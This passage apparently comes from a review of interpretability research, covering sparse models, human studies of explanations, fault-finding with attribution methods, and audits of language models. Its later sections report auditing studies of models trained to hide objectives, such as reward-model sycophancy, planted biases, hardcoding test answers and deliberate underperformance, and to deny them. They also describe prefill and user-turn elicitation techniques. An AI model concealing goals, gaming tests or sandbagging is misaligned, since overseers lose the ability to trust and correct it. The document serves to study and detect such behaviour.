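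Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the circuit for a task made the model much worse at that task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another records whether the mark is single or double. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model uses it.

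Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone.

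For study by hand, the researchers chose circuits that seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The circuits also aren't fully faithful. Fixing the unused parts at their average values is a fairly gentle test. The circuits did much worse on a stricter test, which replaces those parts' values with ones from other, randomly chosen text.

### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model takes one day to train, its sparse counterpart would take from about three months to almost three years on the same machine.

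Sparse models, in which most of the weights are zero, run inefficiently on the chips that companies use for AI, because those chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers. According to Gao and colleagues, the parts of an Nvidia H100 that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can perform about 60 trillion. When the nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, a program has to either multiply all the zeros or use the slower parts. The researchers see room for improvement but think that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

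For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but also makes the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, but they found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Kimi K3 has at least tens of thousands of times as many weights in total. Barez and colleagues say the method's main limitation is unstable training and poor scalability, and also mention the extra computing power it needs.

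One way to avoid the compute needed to build a capable sparse model is to use a smaller one to study an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and the dense model's at each layer. They changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important subjects such as deception. This would take less compute, but the sparse model would become another surrogate, and people would have to check that it was faithful to the dense one.

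Other designs require smaller changes or are further from practical use. Barez and colleagues describe work that retrains an existing language model so that each attention head looks at only a few words. The model performs almost as well as before and its attribution graphs become simpler, but the rest of the network remains just as dense. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace the weight on each connection with a curve that people can plot, similar to additive models stacked in layers. They take more computation to train than ordinary networks, and nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the size of a large language model.

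### Whether a single weight means anything

Lipton's definition of decomposability requires every parameter to have a meaning. A small circuit for one task doesn't establish that, because the same weight might do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested weights one at a time across the full range of a model's training text.

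They used four models: the sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that share a design and learned from simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. For each weight in their sample, the test has four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on a body of text, and record where its predictions change. This is an ablation.
2. Show a language model the passages where they change most, and ask it for a short description of what those places have in common. The description comes with a Python function that returns true or false for any position in a text. The researchers collect 100 candidates for each weight.
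3. Score each candidate by restoring the weight only where the function returns true, and then only where it returns false.
4. Take the best candidate and score it again on text that the language model never saw.

The score in step 3 depends on how much of the damage each restoration repairs. If L₀ is the model's original prediction error, L₁ the error without the weight, and L the error after a partial restoration, the share repaired is

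1 − (L − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

Suppose removing a weight raises the error from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the description applies brings the error down to 2.001, which repairs 90% of the damage. Restoring it only where the description doesn't apply brings the error down to 2.009, which repairs 10%. The description has therefore captured most of the places where the weight matters. A description passes if restoring the weight where the description applies repairs at least 75% of the damage and restoring it elsewhere repairs at most 25%. The description must also apply to no more than half of all positions, because otherwise a function that always returned true would get a perfect score.

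One weight in the code model passed with the description "import or from keywords". Restoring it at those two words repaired all the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired none.

A description might still pass because of quirks in the text, so the researchers split their text into 12 slices. They wrote the descriptions using the first slice, checked them on another, and scored them on the remaining ten. A weight counts as robustly interpretable only if its average score over those ten is reliably high enough.

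| Model | Same text | One new slice | Robust over ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of the nonzero weights. The comparison between the two story models is the most informative, because they have the same design and learned from the same stories. On the original text, the sparse model's percentage of interpretable weights is less than twice the dense model's, but after the strictest check it is more than six times the dense model's. Most of the apparent successes in the dense models depended on which text the researchers happened to use.

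The interpretable weights are concentrated among those with large effects. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the large-effect weights passed the strictest check. Some weights also had more specific roles than their neuron. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zero weights are trivially interpretable, since they do nothing, and conclude that the great majority of the parameters in these sparse models have an explanation. This is true but not very informative, because about 99% of the code model's weights are zero, and the conclusion would hold even if nobody could explain any of the others. Of the nonzero weights, 85% failed the robust test.

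Some of these weights may have a meaning that the test can't express. The Python functions mostly look at one word or its neighbours, so they can't describe a weight that matters only when the text refers to a person. The percentages also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Switching among four description-writing models changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, and the stronger ones found more meanings. The ranking of the four tested models stayed the same.

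Even a weight that passes isn't fully explained, because the description covers when the weight matters but not what it does. With the lender's formula, this would be like knowing that the weight on late payments affects only people who have paid late, but not knowing whether late payments count for or against them.

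## What people understand from each type

If the types are levels of understanding, people should do better with a model whose parts have a meaning than with a black box, and better still with one they can work through by hand. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction on thousands of people. The largest experiments covered here date from 2018 to 2020 and use small models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 focus more on counterfactuals and on explanations that language models generate for their own outputs.

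"Understanding" a model can mean being able to predict its output, noticing when the output is wrong, or just feeling that one understands it. Studies often measure only one of these. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) counts how many of 20 AI decisions each participant predicts correctly, and separately asks how well participants think they understand the AI. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tests whether a language model's descriptions of explanatory charts help people, and measures time spent on the page and perceived understanding, trust and helpfulness. People could give high ratings for all three without being able to predict any of the model's decisions.

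### Predicting a price model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. Some people had a model that used all eight facts and others had one that used only two, and in each case some saw the weights while others saw a black box. The two-input model was

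price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, participants studied ten apartments and then guessed what the model would predict for new ones. People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed most accurately, as the order of levels would suggest. But people who saw the weights of the eight-input model guessed least accurately, even compared with people who had a black box. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

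The larger model is more or less decomposable because each of its eight weights can be read in dollars, but showing people those weights made them worse at predicting its output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, though they hadn't planned this comparison. They also mention that people may have been confused because the model subtracted money for extra rooms to correct for overlap with other inputs.

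### Working models out by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested simulatability more directly by asking 1,000 people online to work out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and the other two models as arithmetic worksheets. They then had to say what the model would output if one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. Guessing would get each question right half the time.

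| Model | Worked out the output | Answered the "what if" question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The ranking matches the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks. It fits the nested levels less well. A small tree and a small regression can both reach the top level, while multi-layer networks are not on the scale. But on the hand calculation, the tree scored 13 points higher than the regression, and the regression scored only 4 points higher than the network, a difference that could be due to chance.

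The inputs had names like "a" and "b" and meant as little as the data broker's factors, but most people could still trace the trees.

Some of the regression's difficulty came from the worksheet. Its last step was to calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer yes if the result was above 0.5. That happens exactly when the total is above zero, so people who knew this could have skipped the calculation. A better worksheet would probably have raised the scores for the regression and the network.

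Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer needs for each prediction. People took longer as the count rose, and for trees they also made more mistakes. Even within a single tree, one input needed 17 operations and another 32. Some people spent more than half an hour on a network. Rule sets gave different results in earlier experiments with 900 people, which Slack and colleagues describe. More complex rules slowed people down but had no significant effect on accuracy.

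In the study *Rules or Weights?* (2026), 340 people used weights, rules or both to predict the outputs of models of wine quality and mushroom edibility. They did worse on counterfactual questions than on ordinary predictions, because counterfactual questions required them to reason backwards. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the tree scores above, since Slack and colleagues told people what had changed and asked only for the new output.

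People can also misread a model that is fully visible. Sokol and Vogt cite a 2022 study in which people were shown a decision tree and asked to name its most important input. They tended to pick the one in the first question, which isn't necessarily the most important. In the tree about mortgages and car loans, for example, both loans matter equally, even though one comes first.

### A survey that asked about both properties

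The nested scheme also implies that people who can work out a formula's output should understand how its parts behave, so simulatability and decomposability should go together. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) used separate survey questions for the two properties. The researchers generated 1,000 random formulas from arithmetic, powers, roots, sines and cosines, and prepared 1,000 multiple-choice questions on each property. Each respondent got four questions on each property and rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 4. The researchers recruited through university departments, Reddit and Twitter, and received 334 responses, or 2,672 answers.

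The simulatability questions asked for a formula's output or for the graph that matched it. One gave the formula

(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The top comes to 41 and the bottom to about −1, so the answer is −41.

The decomposability questions asked how a formula behaves as one variable moves through a range, for instance whether it always has a value and whether that value stays within limits. One asked about

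5 × √sin(x − 3.14)

for x between −1 and 1. The result stays within limits because a sine is never more than 1. But it doesn't always have a value, because the sine is negative when x is positive, and negative numbers have no real square root.

Virgolin and colleagues don't report whether the two kinds of score moved together. They pooled the answers, on the assumption that both kinds of question measure interpretability equally well. They then grouped formulas with similar features, multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence, and fitted an equation to the 73 groups that had at least ten answers:

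score = 79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5o − 3.4n − 4.5c

Here s is the number of symbols in the formula, o is the number of operations, n is the number of operations that aren't basic arithmetic, and c is how often one of those applies directly to the result of another. Adding a term such as "+ 4x" lowers the score by 1.8 points, while taking the square root of an expression's sine lowers it by 12.7. The equation accounts for about half of the variation in the scores.

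Because of the pooling, the equation can't show whether nested operations make formulas harder to calculate, make their parts harder to understand, or just make people less confident. Virgolin and colleagues have published the survey results and both sets of formulas, so readers could check. Checking would still reveal little about decomposability in Lipton's sense, though. The variables x₁ and x₂ have no everyday meaning, so the questions mostly test whether people know how roots and sines behave.

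The researchers then used the equation in a program that searches for formulas to fit data. On most of their datasets, the program found more accurate formulas than a program that simply kept formulas short. They thought its formulas were arguably easier to interpret too, but they judged this themselves by looking at the formulas.

### Noticing the model's mistakes

The apartment experiments also tested whether people catch the model's errors. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overprices apartments with too many bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the two-input model priced at $1,516,000. People who could see the weights had the information to spot the problem, but in the first two experiments their price estimates were closer to the model's inflated price than those of people with a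 black box.

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants wrote down their own estimate for every apartment before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, half received a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the weights did worse again, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

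The researchers think the weights draw people's attention away from the apartment. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people had just guessed the model's prediction, and those who could see the weights guessed high. But anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left out the guessing and people who saw the weights still did worse unless they got the warning.

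The people who were best at predicting the model's estimates were no better at correcting them. They also didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped. On those apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but the model alone was more accurate than either group.

These participants were members of the public, pricing one apartment after another. The researchers used the weights to examine the model itself. They saw from the weights that it would overvalue bathrooms, and designed the odd apartments around that flaw. The team on the pneumonia project was in a similar position. Perhaps readable weights mainly help people who are examining the model, and hinder those who should be focusing on the individual case.

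### Whether post-hoc explanations help people predict

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on 32 students who had taken computer science or statistics. The methods were applied to two models, one that predicted whether film reviews were positive and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Students predicted a model's output, then saw explanations, then predicted again. In one version, they studied explained examples and predicted the output for new cases. In the other, they saw a case with its explanation and predicted what the model would do when the case was altered. The researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong half the time, so students couldn't succeed just by knowing the right answer.

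The explanation methods were:

- **LIME**, which gives weights for the inputs near one case
- **Anchor**, which gives a condition under which the output will very probably stay the same
- **Prototype**, a network that classifies each case by its most similar stored example and shows that example
- **Decision boundary**, which shows the steps from the case to a similar one with the opposite output
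- **Composite**, which combines the other four

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns group the answers one way, and the last two group the same answers another way. Bold marks statistically significant changes.

| Method | Film reviews | Income | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
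| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on the income data and prototypes on altered cases clearly helped. Even these results are uncertain, because the study made 20 comparisons and about one would come out significant by chance if no method worked. Only LIME is a post-hoc method, since the prototype network has its explanation built in. However, most of the margins of error are around nine or ten points, so the study could easily have missed real benefits.

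In one failure, the model had rated a review positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition. The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the explanation no longer applied and gave students no basis for predicting the new rating. The model's answer changed to negative, which only 7 of 13 responses across all the methods predicted.

Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared people who got no explanation with people who got counterfactuals that named either a single value, like the ones our lender could send, or a range of values. Only the ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model. If the lender told its applicant that it would have accepted her with "five years or more" in the job, instead of "five years", she would also know that six years would be enough.

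### Feeling that one understands

According to the same paper, people consistently report understanding a model better after seeing single-value counterfactuals, although several earlier studies that tested understanding found no improvement. Hase and Bansal found something similar when they asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model gave its answer. LIME and the composite got the highest ratings, but the composite didn't clearly help students predict the model's answers. A student who rated an explanation 5 instead of 4 was anywhere from about 3 percentage points less likely to about 5 more likely to predict correctly, so the ratings may be unrelated to how well students predict.

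Participants in the first apartment experiment said they were slightly more confident in the predictions of the visible two-input model than in those of the eight-input black box. But they didn't follow the two-input model's predictions any more closely, and the difference in confidence didn't appear in the second experiment.

The gap between users' confidence and their accuracy is wider for language models that explain themselves. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and predicted its answers to related questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions again.

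The explanations helped most when they included a criterion that also applied to the new question. They could also mislead people: one explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from it that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive explanation that doesn't reveal what determines the next answer.

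### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers increasingly ask one language model to predict another. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, collected self-explanations from 18 models that had answered questions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

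(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on which model was explaining itself. Self-explanations also helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But between 5% and 15% of self-explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women swapped places.

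The same formula gives about 5% for Hong and Roth's volunteers. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people may get less from these explanations than language models do.

The benefit also seems to depend on the kind of question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts, where ordinary self-explanations did not help the predicting models. Researchers then trained the explaining models to give better explanations. The new explanations helped weak predictors but harmed strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

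Hong and Roth compared how much explanations helped people and language models make accurate predictions. Explanations raised a weaker language-model judge's average accuracy by about 31 points, a stronger one's by about 15, and people's by 2. Some of the gap may arise because the language-model judges could apparently decline to predict, while people had to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, where chance agreement would be 50%.

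*ConSim* (2025), which uses language models as stand-in users on a large scale, treats its results as an approximation that can justify later studies with people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives stand-ins the easier task of ranking explanation methods in the same order as people do, and tests 14 models against five human studies. A stand-in can misjudge how well people do and still get the order right, as long as its errors are similar for each method. Suppose people score 64% with one method and 60% with another. A stand-in that overestimates these scores by 8 and 10 points gets 72% and 70%, which preserves the order. If it overestimates them by 3 and 10 points, it gets 67% and 70%, which reverses the order. Hase and Bansal mostly measured differences of only a few points, so a stand-in would need very similar errors across those methods to rank them correctly.

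## Which types find faults in models

The people who missed a model's mistakes in the apartment experiments were pricing apartments, not looking for faults. To test which methods help people find faults, researchers plant one in a model and check whether a method reveals it. A success is stronger evidence that the method helps if a simple test would have missed the fault and the person using the method didn't already suspect it.

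### Planted faults in image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted faults into three classes by where they arise: training data with misleading patterns or wrong labels, faulty code that resets some of the model's parameters, and inputs unlike anything in the training data, given to a model that otherwise works well. They tested 15 post-hoc attribution methods on these faults, including saliency maps, LIME, Kernel SHAP and several methods that change the rules for tracing an output back through the network.

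Researchers planted a misleading pattern by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Most of the 15 attribution methods tested showed this. Each method's map was compared with one that marks only the background, on a scale where 1 means identical and random noise scores almost 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while the other two, both variants of saliency maps, scored below 0.1. All 15 did well against a more lenient target based on the method's own map of an empty background.

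The methods did worse on the other faults:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10% of the labels. A mislabelled picture got nearly the same attributions as it did from a network that had learned its correct label.
- **Reset parameters.** They reset a network's layers one at a time, starting from the output. Several methods kept producing almost the same map, so they couldn't distinguish a working network from a broken one.
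- **Unfamiliar inputs.** They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things. Some maps looked much like those from a network trained on clothing, although for most methods the two ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the model's predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. Depending on the attribution method, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, 2 or 3 for one that relied on backgrounds, and 1 or 2 for one trained on wrong labels. The testers were therefore least likely to recommend the model trained on wrong labels, even though the attributions don't show that fault. As their reason, they mostly cited the predicted breeds, which they could see were wrong.

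With the background fault, most testers noticed that the map didn't highlight the part they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on predictions they can't judge. A loan officer, for example, can't tell from an application whether the applicant will repay.

### Faults that nobody suspects

In the background test, the researchers knew which fault to look for. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the user doesn't. In its hypothetical example, an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images.

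The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every training picture in one class. To test whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the network had placed in other classes and counted how many switched to the signal's class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched with every signal.

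The study tested three kinds of post-hoc method: attributions, a ranking of the training pictures that most influenced an output, and TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies. When the researchers knew the signal and tested for it, attributions and TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes but did poorly on the blur. Attributions also gave false alarms, often marking the tag even when the network did not use it.

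To simulate an unsuspected fault, the researchers compared explanations from normal and faulty networks on pictures without the signal. TCAV's scores for ordinary medical concepts showed no significant difference. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions fail here too, though their figures are less clear. When the signal was the tag, maps from the two networks had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four attribution methods, so they did differ. But the engineer has only one network, so can't make this comparison, and a map of an untagged knee can't highlight a tag. An engineer who browsed enough X-rays would probably find some tagged ones, though.

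The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Only some heard in advance about possible misleading signals. The table shows their median recommendations, on the same scale of 1 to 5.

| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
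| Attributions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who received both a warning and TCAV explanations rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, explanations lowered its rating only from 4 to 3, which left people undecided.

This matters because someone who already suspects the tag hardly needs a debugging tool. She can paste the tag onto untagged X-rays and count how many diagnoses change, which is how the researchers knew their networks were faulty. The tool would be most valuable for finding faults that nobody has thought to test for. The rule learner in the pneumonia project revealed such a fault when it produced the asthma rule, although nobody had asked about asthma.

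Both studies used image classifiers that are small by current standards, and researchers have developed many other methods since. But the difference between finding an unsuspected fault and confirming a suspected one matters just as much for language models.

### Hidden behaviour in language models

The best-known auditing game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The model had learned to pursue high scores from the automated judges used in training, even where this conflicted with what its developers wanted, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated it without knowing what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model.

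The result doesn't separate the value of seeing inside the model from the value of reading its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to automated auditing agents without telling them about the fault. Agents with descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, a post-hoc method, found the root cause more effectively than agents with baseline tools, and could do so without the training data.

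Clever prompting can also reveal a lot. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use secret information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, one obeyed encoded instructions, and one answered as if it had been told the user's gender. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret, but it was told what kind of secret to look for, so the task was closer to confirming a suspicion than to finding an unknown fault.

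The baseline guesser had only a prompt and the model's reply. Sparse autoencoder features usually did better than this baseline, as did the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate layer into words as if it were the last one. But two black-box techniques worked better when the prompt asked for the secret directly. One forced the model to begin its reply with words such as "My secret is:", and the other made it write the user's next message. Both revealed the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time, but almost no technique worked well on the secret word.

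Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case its activations may contain no trace of the secret. They also found that tests with planted secrets can overstate how well internal methods work. In an earlier draft, these methods were unrealistically good at finding the secret word because training had biased the model's activations towards it. To prevent this, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

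For AuditBench, a much larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained every version, either weakly or strongly, not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses per investigation. One correct guess was enough, so wrong guesses didn't lower the scores.

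| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Many varied raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Many varied forced openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

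The top three are black-box tools in which another language model writes the varied inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often didn't use these techniques. It never tried raw text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

Internal methods helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For these models, the methods raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

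Individual cases show why the averages are so close. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with sparse autoencoder features. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, a topic it had no other reason to suspect. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

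Another model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. No internal method helped the agent discover this. But when the model had to write the user's turn, it generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the bias in almost every run.

Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but failed to use it. For a model that cheated on coding problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests, the autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. With honesty steering, models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable agent might get more from the same tools.

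Black-box methods don't always perform best. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. They also note that training a model in one narrow behaviour may leave unusually clear traces inside it. If so, internal methods probably do better on AuditBench than they would in a real audit.

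### Odd behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* avoids this problem by studying behaviour that arose on its own. In one example, Google's model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because of misleading parameter names. An automated investigator finds such behaviour, edits the prompt and runs the model again to see what changes. Another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the original transcript and predicts whether a particular edit would change the behaviour.

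Some of these agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved on reading the transcript. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the proposed cause and the behaviour, but the agent could usually see both in the transcript anyway. The output almost never contained a statement that one had caused the other.

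The agent received a proposed cause and only had to judge it, so the experiment tests how well it can confirm a cause more than how well it can find one. The researchers also note that most of the behaviours were simple, and that internal tools may work better on more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. But they don't find it encouraging that the tools failed to help where the answers were easy to check.

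*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets a related task, in which a method must predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad maths problem would still succeed on altered versions of it. In preliminary tests on one model with 8 billion parameters, a probe on the activations was right up to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used the model's confidence during its written reasoning reached 69%. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking of the two methods could change.

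### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only detect concepts researchers have already named. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could compete with probes at detecting one such concept, harmful intent in prompts. The results were one reason the team gave autoencoders lower priority.

An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on unfamiliar data that included new kinds of jailbreak, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A classifier with about 20 autoencoder features could fit the training examples but did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar data, although the team had hoped that using only a few features would leave less opportunity to learn spurious correlations. A classifier with a single feature couldn't even fit the training examples. The autoencoder's reconstruction was missing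 some of the relevant information, though the team wasn't sure how much this explained. Another possible reason is that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts.

However, the autoencoder did find a fault that nobody had suspected. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. In the team's data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a classifier could do well by detecting punctuation. The researchers doubt that they would have noticed this with probes alone, unless they had read through the data. They removed the difference before the final comparison, which probably also helped the linear probe.

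In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler baselines without an autoencoder could also identify spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets. Smith and colleagues describe one way to do this, which is to run a linear probe over general text and read the passages where it responds most strongly. If the probe has learned to detect question marks, those passages should be full of them. Someone still has to think of checking the probe, whereas an autoencoder's features come with labels.

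Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this difference explains much of the conflicting evidence about autoencoders. The tasks where autoencoders do badly, such as detecting a given concept or steering a model towards it, start with a concept that researchers have already named. In the tasks where they do well, researchers are trying to find the concepts, such as those that predict how many people click on a headline.

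*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searched the data used in the later stages of training the language model Tulu 3 for spurious correlations. It found that maths prompts in a particular format made the model include the phrase "I hope it is correct" in its answers. The quirk was harmless, but nobody had planted it.

An autoencoder's list of features can be very incomplete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data built from features chosen by the researchers. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. If the lender searched such a list and found no feature for pregnancy, it would learn very little about whether its network tracks pregnancy.

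### Faults that developers have traced

Developers now use internal methods on their own models before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes trying activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools in its alignment assessment. Anthropic later explained that the team used contrasting prompts to pick out relevant groups of features from the enormous number that were active. Choosing these prompts requires some idea of what to look for.

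In the clearest case from that audit, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations, which suggested that the model had mistaken small cues for signs that the user's first language was, for example, Russian. In five transcripts, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model switched to it.

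One prompt mentioned vodka, which might have caused the Russian reply, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led the team to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English and paired with replies still in the original language.

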